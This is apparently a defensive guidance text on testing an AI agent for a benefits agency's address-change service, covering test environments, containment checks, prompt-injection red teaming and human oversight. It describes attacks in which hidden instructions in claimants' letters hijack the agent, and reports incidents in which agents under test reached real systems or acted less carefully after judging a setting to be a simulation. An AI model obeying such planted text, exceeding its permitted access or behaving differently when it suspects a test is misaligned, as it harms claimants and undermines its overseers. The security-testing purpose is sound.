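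A published score is still useful for drawing up a shortlist. Rystrøm and colleagues propose using their criteria to measure how much a public body can learn from a benchmark, and they accept that general tests of using office software or following a required format measure relevant abilities. If five models are available, the agency might drop two that often passed malformed values to tools in a published test. A low score on easy tasks is stronger evidence than a high one, because a model that cannot fill in simple fields will not cope with housing letters, but one that can may still misread them.

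Published costs can also narrow the choice. At 5p a case, processing 200,000 cases a year would cost £10,000, and at 50p it would cost £100,000. The agency should recalculate this with its own cases, because the cost depends on how much text the agent processes for each one. A benchmark score applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and tools, so the agency needs to test the agent again after replacing the benchmark's instructions and tools with its own.

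### Building the test environment

For its own tests, the agency needs copies of everything the agent uses. The rules engine can be the same code as in the live service. The record system should be the same version with the same permissions, and the address directory can be a recent copy. The agency also needs a program that accepts and stores letters in place of the print room.

Some older record systems have no test copy. In that case, the agency can write a stand-in that handles only the few requests the agent makes. The stand-in has to refuse whatever the real system would refuse, or the agent will pass tests it should fail. The agency can find differences with little extra work by running the existing integration tests on both systems and comparing the answers.

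Baek and colleagues built most of their tools as local servers that behaved almost exactly like the real services. This let them set the dates on emails and files to fit each scenario, which a live service would not allow. They also left irrelevant files and history in place. If an agent receives only the documents it needs, testers cannot see whether it would have opened others.

#### Synthetic records

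Synthetic records, which describe people who do not exist, keep real claimants' details out of the test and away from the model's supplier, but they tend to be too tidy. Rystrøm and colleagues cite a review of benchmarks which found that nearly half added large amounts of machine-generated material to a small core of real examples. Such material can contain regular patterns that inflate scores. The agency should therefore include the irregularities found in its real records, such as two surnames in one field, a partner with a separate claim, a postcode with a missing digit and a note left over from 2019. Staff who handle changes of address know these irregularities better than the developers do.

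A realistic test also needs a claimant to answer the agent's questions. Both institutes used a second language model to play the user, giving it a private set of facts and instructions to answer briefly. The simulated user sometimes swapped roles with the agent, and according to BABL AI, some simulated users misled the agents. A tester should read the simulated claimant's side of a failed conversation before attributing the failure to the agent.

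#### Failing tools and ambiguous documents

Faults that are rare in live use need deliberate tests. If one in every 2,000 saves times out after the record has changed, about 100 claimants a year will meet the problem, but a random sample of 3,000 cases will contain only one or two such cases. The British framework recommends fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause such failures. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest chaos testing, a broader method in which engineers disrupt parts of a running system to see how the rest responds. For the address-change agent, testers might stop the rules engine for an hour, supply an outdated record or make the directory offer two flats with nearly the same address.

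Testers should agree on the right result for each ambiguous document before the test. A letter might show both the landlord's address and the tenant's, give a date without a year, or name the claimant's sister instead of the claimant. Two caseworkers can decide each case separately, and where they disagree, the right result is probably a question to the claimant or a referral. The set should also include letters that look ambiguous but are clear when read carefully. Without them, an agent that referred everything to staff would get full marks even though it saved no work.

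### Singapore's sandbox

Singapore's government has tried agents on public-sector tasks under controlled conditions. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes a sandbox that Google and three government agencies launched in August 2025 and ran for about four months. The participants tested computer-use agents, which work from screenshots of web pages and click and type as a person would. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*, Teo said that agencies would get early access to Project Mariner, a Google tool of this kind.

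One use was quality assurance for government websites. The agent measured response times, tried the search functions and looked for faulty pages. It correctly identified the inactive pages, filler text and web addresses left over from a staging site that testers had planted. Planting faults is a sound method because the testers know what the agent should find. The official summary gives no figure for false alarms, which would determine how much work the agent saves.

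In another trial, agents tested the safety of chatbots by entering large numbers of prompts in different languages and formats. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* reports that the agents entered the prompts with close to full accuracy. This is good evidence that an agent can operate a test, but entering a prompt correctly is much easier than judging whether the chatbot's reply is safe. Early on, the model's own content filters interrupted the work by blocking some of the test prompts.

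The use case closest to the address-change service was helping people apply for social assistance. The agent guided users through a whole application and asked about missing or inconsistent financial details. The testers also gave it information the application did not need. In a significant number of cases, the agent entered some of that information in the form, and it only occasionally asked a person first. It also sometimes left the government website for other, potentially malicious sites after misreading text on the page as an instruction. A test that checked only whether the form was complete would have passed many of the applications that contained unnecessary personal data.

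The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore says the trial showed strong potential, and Google, which co-led it, also supplied the tool. The published summary describes what the agents did but gives no failure rates, so it cannot support a decision to release a similar agent. The results do support limiting the address-change agent to its narrow tool, which has no field for extra financial details and cannot open another website.

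### Agents that behave differently in a test

Unlike a web form, a language model may handle an invented claimant differently from a real one, because signs of a test are part of the text from which it generates its next action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that an agent may also behave as if it were being tested when it is not.

Baek and colleagues found what they call "simulation-aware behavior" in agents doing routine office tasks, even though the researchers had disguised the local web addresses and file paths that might reveal a test. They based this finding on a qualitative review of the runs, which does not establish how common the behavior is.

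The clearest evidence that such beliefs affect actions comes from hacking tests that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, in which three Claude models reached real systems. The test instructions wrongly stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. One model, Mythos 5, wrote in its reasoning that its planned action would be unacceptable if the internet was real. It then concluded that the setting was a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, and went ahead. An older model, Opus 4.7, continued even after concluding in its reasoning that it had reached a real system, while a newer internal model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

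An agent may be more careful in a test than in live service, which is the usual concern, or it may be less careful. In the Mythos 5 case, the belief that nothing was real was associated with less care. Either effect would make the failure rate measured in testing a poor guide to live service. For example, an address-change agent might skip phone confirmation because the claimant looked fictional, or ask for it only because the case looked like a test.

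The agency can reduce the signs of a test. Claimants should not have names like "Test Person 7", and their records should not all carry the same creation date. The agent should have the same instructions as in live use, with no mention of a simulation. The team can then measure how much the remaining signs matter by running matched cases, half with realistic details and half with obvious test labels. If the agent makes clearly more mistakes in one half, its behaviour depends on the labels, and the team should not rely on the average across both halves. If the error rates are similar, some doubt remains, since the model may recognise both halves as tests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend changing the conditions of a test, including its timing and whether other agents are present.

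Searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested takes little effort and is worth doing, but finding none is weak evidence that the agent did not recognise the test. The strongest check is to compare the test results with the agent's first supervised work on real cases, which the agency can only do later.

### Tests that reached real systems

A conventional test can also affect people outside the test environment, for example by emailing real customers, but it does so by following steps that somebody wrote. An agent chooses its own steps, and in 2026 several agents under test chose steps that affected outsiders.

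Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, the earliest in April, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations by publication, and neither had noticed the access. Computers that should have had no internet access were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

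The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem the same month, although in this case the internet connection was intentional. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

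Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while 10 in 122 is about one in 12. Neither rate is an estimate for a benefits agent, because both organisations had asked the agents to break into something and had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers get. The mistakes in setting up and monitoring the tests are more relevant to a public body. Two experienced organisations were wrong about whether a network was closed, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation while it ran. A benefits agency with a new test environment and an outside supplier could easily make either mistake.

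### Containment checks before the first run

The incidents and the design of the address-change service suggest the following checks. The team should complete them before the agent's first run and repeat the network checks whenever someone changes the environment.

1. Try every way out. From each computer that the agent or its tools use, a tester attempts to reach a public website, an outside mail server and the live record system. Only the connection to the model's host should work. Reading the configuration is not enough, because a mistake in it is exactly what the tester is looking for.
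2. Try the test credentials on the live systems, which should reject them.
3. Send a trial letter, text message and email, and find each of them in the store that is meant to catch them.
4. Compare invented names, web domains and phone numbers with real ones. In one of the incidents that Anthropic reported, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website.
5. Tell the agent truthfully which systems it may use and which it may not. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of this kind would probably have kept its models off the internet. The network block is still necessary, because the statement is only an instruction.
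6. Give every case a permitted ending. AISI found that faulty instructions had sometimes made its challenge appear impossible within the rules, and it suspects that near-impossible tasks encourage agents to break them. Fault injection can create the same situation by accident, so the agent should be able to hand a case to staff even when every other tool has failed.
7. Watch the runs live, with alerts for any action outside the agreed scope, and rehearse stopping them. The person on duty needs the authority to stop a run without asking anyone.
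8. Reset the records, files and memory between runs. Later agents in AISI's tests found and used material that an earlier one had left behind.
9. Name one person who confirms all of this in writing, including the parts that a supplier runs.

Some of these checks make the test less realistic. For example, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, sets aside phone numbers for use in drama. These numbers are safe to put in synthetic records, but a model may recognise them as fictional. The agency can use more ordinary-looking numbers if it has already shown that the test system cannot make calls.

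The connection to the model's host is harder to contain, because the agency needs it to test the agent. Some suppliers let a model search the web or run code on the supplier's computers, where the agency's network block has no effect. The team should switch these features off in the supplier's settings, then ask the agent to fetch a page from a website the agency controls and check the website's log for a visit.

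## Validating security

Most of the address-change agent is ordinary software, so the benefits agency's security team can start with the tests it ran on the older web form. Those tests will find ordinary weaknesses, which are common in agents. The web form could not act on instructions hidden in a claimant's letter, so the tests will not show how often the model does.

### Tests that carry over

Penetration testers attack the agent's upload page, its servers and the record system's interface much as they would attack any other service, and they need no knowledge of language models to do so. They might alter a web request to open someone else's case, upload a damaged file to crash the software that reads letters, or check whether a stolen staff password is enough to rewrite the agent's instructions.

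The team also searches for exposed secrets, such as passwords and keys left in code or logs. With an agent, it searches the agent's memory and the text sent to the model as well, because a key in either could end up in a letter to a claimant.

Supplier checks need slightly more work for agents than for ordinary software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of third-party components and limiting agents to approved versions of approved tools. They warn that attackers may publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones, as already happens with software packages. A model also chooses tools partly by their written descriptions, so a misleading description can influence its choice. An agency using agents should therefore approve each tool's description along with its code, and treat a change of wording as a new version.

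Several weaknesses that people associate with agents are old ones in a new place:

| Weakness in an agent | Conventional equivalent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Its key opens every case | A service account with administrator rights | Use the key to request a case the agent is not handling |
| Its key never expires | A password unchanged for years | Try the key the day after a run |
| Several agents share one key | Staff share a login | Check whether the log shows which agent acted |
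| A retired agent's key still works | A former employee's account is still open | Try the key after switching the agent off |
| An add-on tool has more access than it needs | An unreviewed plug-in | Call the other systems using the tool's own credentials |

An invented example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners combines several of these. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool that has more access than it needs, then moves from a customer support agent to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, all without having to trick a language model.

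NIST also treats part of agent security as familiar. In its request for information on the subject (Federal Register, 2026), it notes that organisations already use least privilege and "zero trust", in which a system checks every request, even from inside the network. It describes other measures as novel, including an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developers' instructions above other text the model reads. According to *COSAiS Use Cases*, NIST's planned overlays for agents will use methods similar to those for any software.

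### Instructions in a claimant's letter

When a claimant uploads a letter as proof of her move, software converts it to text and adds it to the model's prompt, which also contains the developers' instructions. The letter could contain an instruction, printed too faintly for a person to notice, to change something else in the agency's records. The model's next output may then be a tool call that makes that change.

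This is indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs no account with the agency and no access to its systems. The claimant may not know about the added line, because her landlord or whoever else wrote the letter could have put it there.

The damage depends on what the agent can access. If the agency had given the agent a general database tool, a landlord with no right to open any record could get the address changed in every one. The record system would accept each request because it came from an authorised user. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with few privileges can get to act for them. Programmers can fix this old problem in conventional software, for example by making the program check what the original requester is allowed to do.

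The narrow tool described earlier greatly limits what an attacker can do. A hostile letter can still influence the address, the date of the move and the purpose of the change, but only in one claimant's case. The claimant might use such a letter to get a false date accepted and receive more housing support. She could also try that by typing a false date into the web form, so the agency's existing fraud checks still apply.

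### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't transfer

SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form, looks like the same problem, and programmers solved it with the parameterised query. To search for a claimant by surname, the program sends the database a command with a marked gap and supplies the surname separately. The database treats whatever arrives in the gap as a surname to look up, never as a command. When used correctly, this method protects against anything entered as a surname, including inputs no tester has tried.

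A language model has no equivalent of that marked gap. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK NCSC, December 2025), David C, a technical director at the agency, explains that a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by labelling the letter as data or training the model to give their instructions priority. But the model still has to interpret the label, so neither works as a boundary. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

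He considers the comparison dangerous because people experienced in web security may assume that they can buy a complete fix. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. He fears that organisations will repeat this with generative AI.

His post is a technical argument on an official blog, not a formal standard, and he words the prediction cautiously. Someone may yet build a model that separates instructions from data, but an agency approving an agent today can't plan on that. It is safer to use controls outside the model to limit the harm the agent can do.

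David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and suggests working out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between two developers that a model's privileges should drop to a person's level while it processes that person's text. A landlord has no right to change benefits records, so the model should have no tools while it reads the landlord's letter. It can return an address and a date, and conventional code can decide whether to use them. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends typed interfaces, which accept only certain kinds of value, so a date field would reject a paragraph of instructions.

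This design does not stop a letter from supplying a false date in the correct format. It also makes the agent less helpful. If a hostel writes to ask the agency to update three residents' records, a caseworker has to do it because the agent cannot.

### The 2025 hijacking tests

Early tests by the US government showed how much a result depends on the attacker. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers agents built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated settings in which an agent has a legitimate task and meets an attack in the data it reads. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

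The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for the model being tested. They developed these on some of the tasks in a simulated office and measured them on tasks they had held back. The strongest of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about a particular workplace.

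CAISI also chose five of the tasks that an attacker might set and repeated the attack on each one 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent for a single attempt to 80 per cent for at least one success in 25 attempts. Some tasks were probably far more resistant than others, because 25 independent attempts with a 57 per cent chance each would almost always have produced a success. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, because the tasks also differ in harm. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to email out someone's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

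The model is now old, so these rates say little about an agent an agency might buy today.

### Attack rates for newer models

The best models now resist most single attempts at indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. All 13 models failed at least once, and the attack success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

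These rates are too high for real services in that the participants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. But they are also too low, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final message also hid what had happened. Nobody would be reading the address-change agent's final messages as they appeared, so the agency should count every harmful action, hidden or not. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 16 per cent, and the more robust models' rates were about 1 to 3 per cent.

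Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so a capable model is not necessarily secure. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that comparing models' resistance to attack can help organisations choose between them.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, resisted prompt injection better than its predecessors. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results in which attackers succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time on one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser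 scenarios. Anthropic reported these results itself in the model's system card, although the security firm Gray Swan designed the 15-attempt test.

An agent's resistance to attack can depend as much on its setting as on its model. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. An agency whose agent reads scanned letters should therefore be wary of a supplier's security figure for a coding agent.

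### The arithmetic of persistence

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 1% per attempt | Chance of at least one success at 0.1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
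| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If 1 per cent of attacks on an agent succeed, someone who sends 100 malicious letters will probably succeed at least once, even though a supplier could describe the agent as 99 per cent secure. An average failure rate is a reasonable guide to ordinary errors, because claimants don't resubmit their cases until the agent makes a mistake. It is less useful for judging security, because attackers do keep trying and one success may be enough.

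Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's success rates for strong attacks on that model as 4.7 per cent on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. The formula predicts 38 per cent within ten and over 99 per cent within 100. The model probably resisted nearly every attack in some scenarios and failed quickly in others. The average hides this difference too, and an attacker will look for the weak scenarios.

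An ordinary limit on submissions also reduces the risk. If the service accepts only five letters a year from each claimant, an attacker with one account and a 1 per cent chance per letter has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in a year. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack early.

Limits on uploads do not, however, stop an attacker who guesses which model the agency uses, refines an attack on it elsewhere and then sends the agency a single letter. The attack may work even if the guess is wrong. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks from their test set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44 and 81 per cent succeeded.

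### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Many published security scores come from a fixed set of attacks, written in advance and identical for every model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about the company's first open-weight model, includes such a test. Reflection placed one standard message in the data that 11 models read, in up to 949 runs per model. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used an automated attacker that changed its approach after each failure. Three of the models appear in both reports:

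| Model | Fixed attack: runs in which it succeeded (Reflection) | Adaptive attacker: scenarios broken within 150 attempts (Kurakin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0–0.1% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 0–0.2% | 95% |

The columns are not directly comparable because the scenarios and surrounding software differed, and one column counts single runs while the other counts scenarios with at least one success. Even so, an agency that saw only the first column would have concluded that these models were almost immune. Reflection itself warns that 0 per cent means no success was observed, not that the failure rate is zero.

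Beam had a similar result. Reflection's fixed attack succeeded in 3 to 4 per cent of runs, and in no more than 0.3 per cent with a short warning in the model's instructions. Gray Swan then tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model that Kurakin and colleagues tested. It resisted attack in 87 of 100 scenarios when the attacker could make up to 150 attempts, but in only 66 when the limit was 320. A team that stopped testing at 150 attempts would have missed 21 of the 34 scenarios in which the model was vulnerable. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, had switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, so a finished product might do better.

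The tests also included harmless goals, such as logging a health reading in the middle of a tutoring booking, so that a model could not pass just by recognising something dangerous. This approach suits the address-change agent because an attacker would want it to make a tool call it already makes routinely, saving an address.

Fixed tests remain useful for rejecting models. In Reflection's test, the single standard message succeeded against one model, Inkling 1T, in more than 43 per cent of runs. An agency has little reason to pay red teamers to study it unless strong defences surround the model.

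### A validation plan

#### Threat model

The team starts by listing who might attack, what text each person can get in front of the model, and what they would gain. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using published lists of known threats, but warn that these may not cover every attack specific to agents. For the address-change agent, the list might begin like this:

| Attacker | Text they control | Possible aim |
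|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Her message and letter | An earlier date of move and a higher payment |
| Author of the letter | A document that the claimant uploads in good faith | Redirecting her post |
| Former partner who knows her password | Messages in her case | Finding out where she lives now |
| Member of staff | Notes in the case file | Making a change that the log attributes to the agent |
| Someone who has taken over a supplier's tool | Anything the tool returns | Copying many records |

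Each row gives the red team a goal. The list also shows where the agency lets strangers' text reach the model without a good reason. For example, if the agent doesn't need old case notes to process a move, removing them stops the staff member from using them to get text to the model.

#### Conventional penetration test

Testers next carry out the usual test of servers, interfaces and logins. The agency also gives them the agent's own credentials and lets them call its tools directly, as if an attacker already controlled everything the model produces. They then try to open other cases, change bank details and send extra letters.

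Testers can find the most damage any prompt injection could do, whatever its wording, by checking what the agent's credentials allow. The result stays valid if the supplier changes the model. If the testers can do something intolerable with those credentials, the agency should fix that before it spends money on red teaming.

#### Adaptive red teaming

Red teamers then try to achieve each goal through text that an attacker could supply, changing their approach after every failure. They should know the agent's instructions and tools, since a determined attacker may learn them. They can develop attacks on some cases and test how well they work on others, as CAISI's team did. They do all of this in the closed test environment.

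Before testing, the team sets a limit on the number of attempts at each attack goal. With 20 goals and a limit of 300 attempts at each, it would need up to 6,000 runs, most of which an automated attacker can carry out. It is still worth paying skilled people to attempt the goals that would cause the most harm if achieved. For each goal, the report should give the number of attempts before the first success, or state that none succeeded within the limit.

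A clean result is weaker evidence in security testing than in reliability testing. If an agent handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without failing, a tester can estimate that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. A red team that fails in 3,000 attacks cannot set a similar limit on the next attacker's chance of success, because its attempts are not a random sample of the attacks other people might try.

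The red team should run its attacks both with and without the controls around the model. The results with every control on apply to the service claimants would use, and comparing them with the other results shows how much the agency depends on each control.

The team should also count how many ordinary tasks the agent completes while under attack, because a letter that only stops the agent from working still leaves a claimant's move unprocessed. In Reflection's main test, Inkling 1T completed 84 per cent of its tasks without an attack and 51 per cent under attack. Another model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, had a low attack rate partly because it completed few tasks.

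#### Identity and permission at each action

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and checking its authorisation at every request. Testers can examine this by making requests that look almost right:

- attach a caseworker's approval for a £10 reduction to a £100 reduction in the same case
- withdraw the agent's permission after it reads the letter but before it saves the address
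- resend a valid request from the previous day
- use a valid key from a computer that does not belong to the agent
- ask the agent to change bank details on behalf of a clerk who has no right to do so

The record system should refuse all five. The £100 reduction is the easiest to overlook. If an approval code is tied only to a case, the record system will accept it for any reduction in that case, so the code has to be tied to the exact change the caseworker saw.

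The log should record both the agent and the person it was acting for. If it records only the agent, an investigator can't tell whether a clerk, a claimant or a hidden instruction led to the change. These tests have fixed correct answers, so the team can add them to its regression suite.

#### Retest

After a fix, the team reruns the attack that worked and gives the red team a new budget to try to get around the fix, because rerunning only the old attack would make it another fixed test.

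A red-team report can become too optimistic even if nobody changes the agent, because attackers' tools improve. Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios using an attacker that was itself powered by a Gemini model. The attacker succeeded in none of the scenarios within 150 attempts when it used any of three weaker models, but in 13 when it used Argon itself. Agencies should therefore record in the report which attacking model or team they used.

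### Recording a finding

A finding that says only "prompt injection possible" gives an approving official almost nothing to work with, since the same is true of every agent. A useful record contains:

- the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and which controls were on
- what access the attacker had at the start, and which text carried the attack
- every tool call that followed, including any that another system refused
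- the number of attempts before the first success, and how often the same attack works when repeated
- the harm it would do to a claimant, and whether staff could undo it
- whether any alert went off, and how long that took
- the fix, the person responsible for it and the result of the retest

The figure for repeated attempts helps developers avoid the common mistake of closing a finding after the attack fails once. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, some did not work again. An attack that works in 3 of 20 reruns can still succeed if the attacker sends a few letters.

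The record should also include attempts that conventional controls stopped. If a letter leads the agent to request another claimant's file and the record system refuses, no claimant is harmed, but the agency learns that only one control prevented the harm. Attack text that works should be kept in a restricted file, because it may also work on other agencies' agents.

### Less access or a better filter

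As a fix, the team can usually add a filter, which is software that looks for hostile instructions in a letter before the model reads it, or remove the access that made the attack harmful.

A filter mostly increases the number of attempts an attacker needs. If it blocks nine attacks in ten, it reduces a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt to 0.1 per cent, and the attacker needs about 1,000 letters instead of 100 for a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Measured gains can be smaller. In the graphical interface that VentureBeat described, safeguards cut the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. David C particularly distrusts filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. Filters also stop some genuine letters. If one wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the agency's 200,000 cases, 2,000 claimants a year would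 have to wait for a caseworker.

Suppose the red team discovers that a man can upload a letter that makes the agent copy his former partner's new address from the household record and save it as his own. His online account then shows him where she lives. The agent is allowed to both read the household record and save an address in his case. Even a low success rate is intolerable, because one success could put her in danger and nobody can take the information back. The fix is to have the record system leave other people's addresses out of what it sends to the agent, so that no letter can make the agent copy them. A tester can confirm with a single request that the addresses are left out.

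A filter is more suitable when the agent needs the access to do its job and staff can repair the harm. For example, the model has to read the date in a letter, so it may sometimes accept a false date from a hostile letter. The agency can filter letters, check a sample and recover any overpayment.

Some cases meet neither condition. If the remaining risk is too high for the system, David C thinks a language model may be the wrong tool. The agency could leave the model out of just part of the service, for example by sending every change of address from someone who has left a violent partner straight to a caseworker.

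## Testing human oversight and recovery from errors

The design of the address-change agent relies on caseworkers to approve any change that would reduce a payment, decide the cases that the agent refers to them and handle the most sensitive moves themselves. Caseworkers can miss mistakes, and the approving official can't tell how many from the words "a caseworker checks it" in a design document. The agency should measure how often human approval fails, as it does with the other components of the service.

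### Before, during and after an action

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human control at three points: approval before the agent acts on a decision, live monitoring and interruption while it works, and auditing and reversal afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives common labels for these roles. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance.

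Approval can stop a wrong letter before it goes out. A caseworker who sees the claimant's message beside the proposed change may notice that the agent has chosen her sister's address for her post. However, approval can't catch a fault that happens later, such as a save that runs twice, or an action that needed no approval, such as opening a partner's income details.

Supervision during the work is better for catching errors that show up across many cases. A supervisor might notice that the agent has redirected 40 claimants' post to one address within an hour and stop the agent, but she would probably miss a single wrong address that looked plausible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, so she would depend on automatic alerts to know where to look.

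Reviewing an agent's work after it has acted can find errors that take time to appear. Returned post may reveal a wrong address, and a monthly sample may show that the agent misreads the date on one landlord's standard letter. The reviewer can spend an hour on a difficult case because nobody is waiting for approval. But the agency has already sent its letter to the claimant by then, so this kind of review mostly protects later claimants.

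The agency should require approval for actions that staff can't fully undo, such as redirecting post, and can check a sample of other actions afterwards.

### Whether reviewers can do the job

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and argues that governments rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. It identifies two flaws. First, people often can't do what the policies expect, because they tend to miss an algorithm's mistakes and sometimes override it when it is right. Second, the policies create a false sense of security, which makes faulty algorithms easier to adopt and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. In the benefits agency, for example, a caseworker might take the blame for a wrong address after her managers gave her 90 seconds to check it.

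Green proposes making institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show empirically that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could use the algorithm only if the public approved.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 1999 flight study in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to remain aware of this tendency, but awareness alone may not help them catch a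 mistake.

The main reply to Green is that reviewers do better when they have relevant knowledge and a reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in three studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

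Green himself discusses a favourable case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff used a tool that scored reports of possible child maltreatment. A fault made the tool show some wrong scores, and staff were more likely to override those than the correct ones. They could compare the score with other information, including what the caller had told them.

This evidence is fairly encouraging for the address-change service, because a caseworker can compare a proposed date with the letter in front of her, which isn't possible with a prediction that someone will reoffend. But thirteen varied studies can't show how well she will check her three-hundredth proposal of the week. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two experiments on human oversight, also concludes that it is hard to help people judge an AI system they know is usually right.

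Reviewers also need a clear task. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests began by grading the tests themselves. They later found it more useful to concentrate on cases where the system was likely to be wrong or where a mistake would matter most, such as a student failing by a few points. The benefits agency could similarly direct caseworkers to look hardest at redirected post and reduced payments, since the agent saves little work if they redo every case.

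#### Information, time and authority

A caseworker can judge a proposed change only if the screen shows the evidence. It should show the claimant's message, the letter, the old and new addresses and the effect on the payment. If it shows only "14 Mill Lane, approve?", even an excellent caseworker cannot tell that the address belongs to the wrong relative.

The reviewer also needs the power to refuse. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, explains that human review must be more than token for an agency to show that a decision is not "solely automated". European guidelines call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. An Austrian court found evidence of real human involvement in controls that included training advisers to make independent assessments, routinely scrutinising results and keeping records.

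The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out similar expectations in its audit toolkit. *Human review* asks that reviewers have suitable qualifications and training, independence and a manageable caseload, and that each override is logged with the reasons for it. However, the ICO's *adm impact assessment* (2026), a draft published in May, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

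### Oversight in existing public organisations

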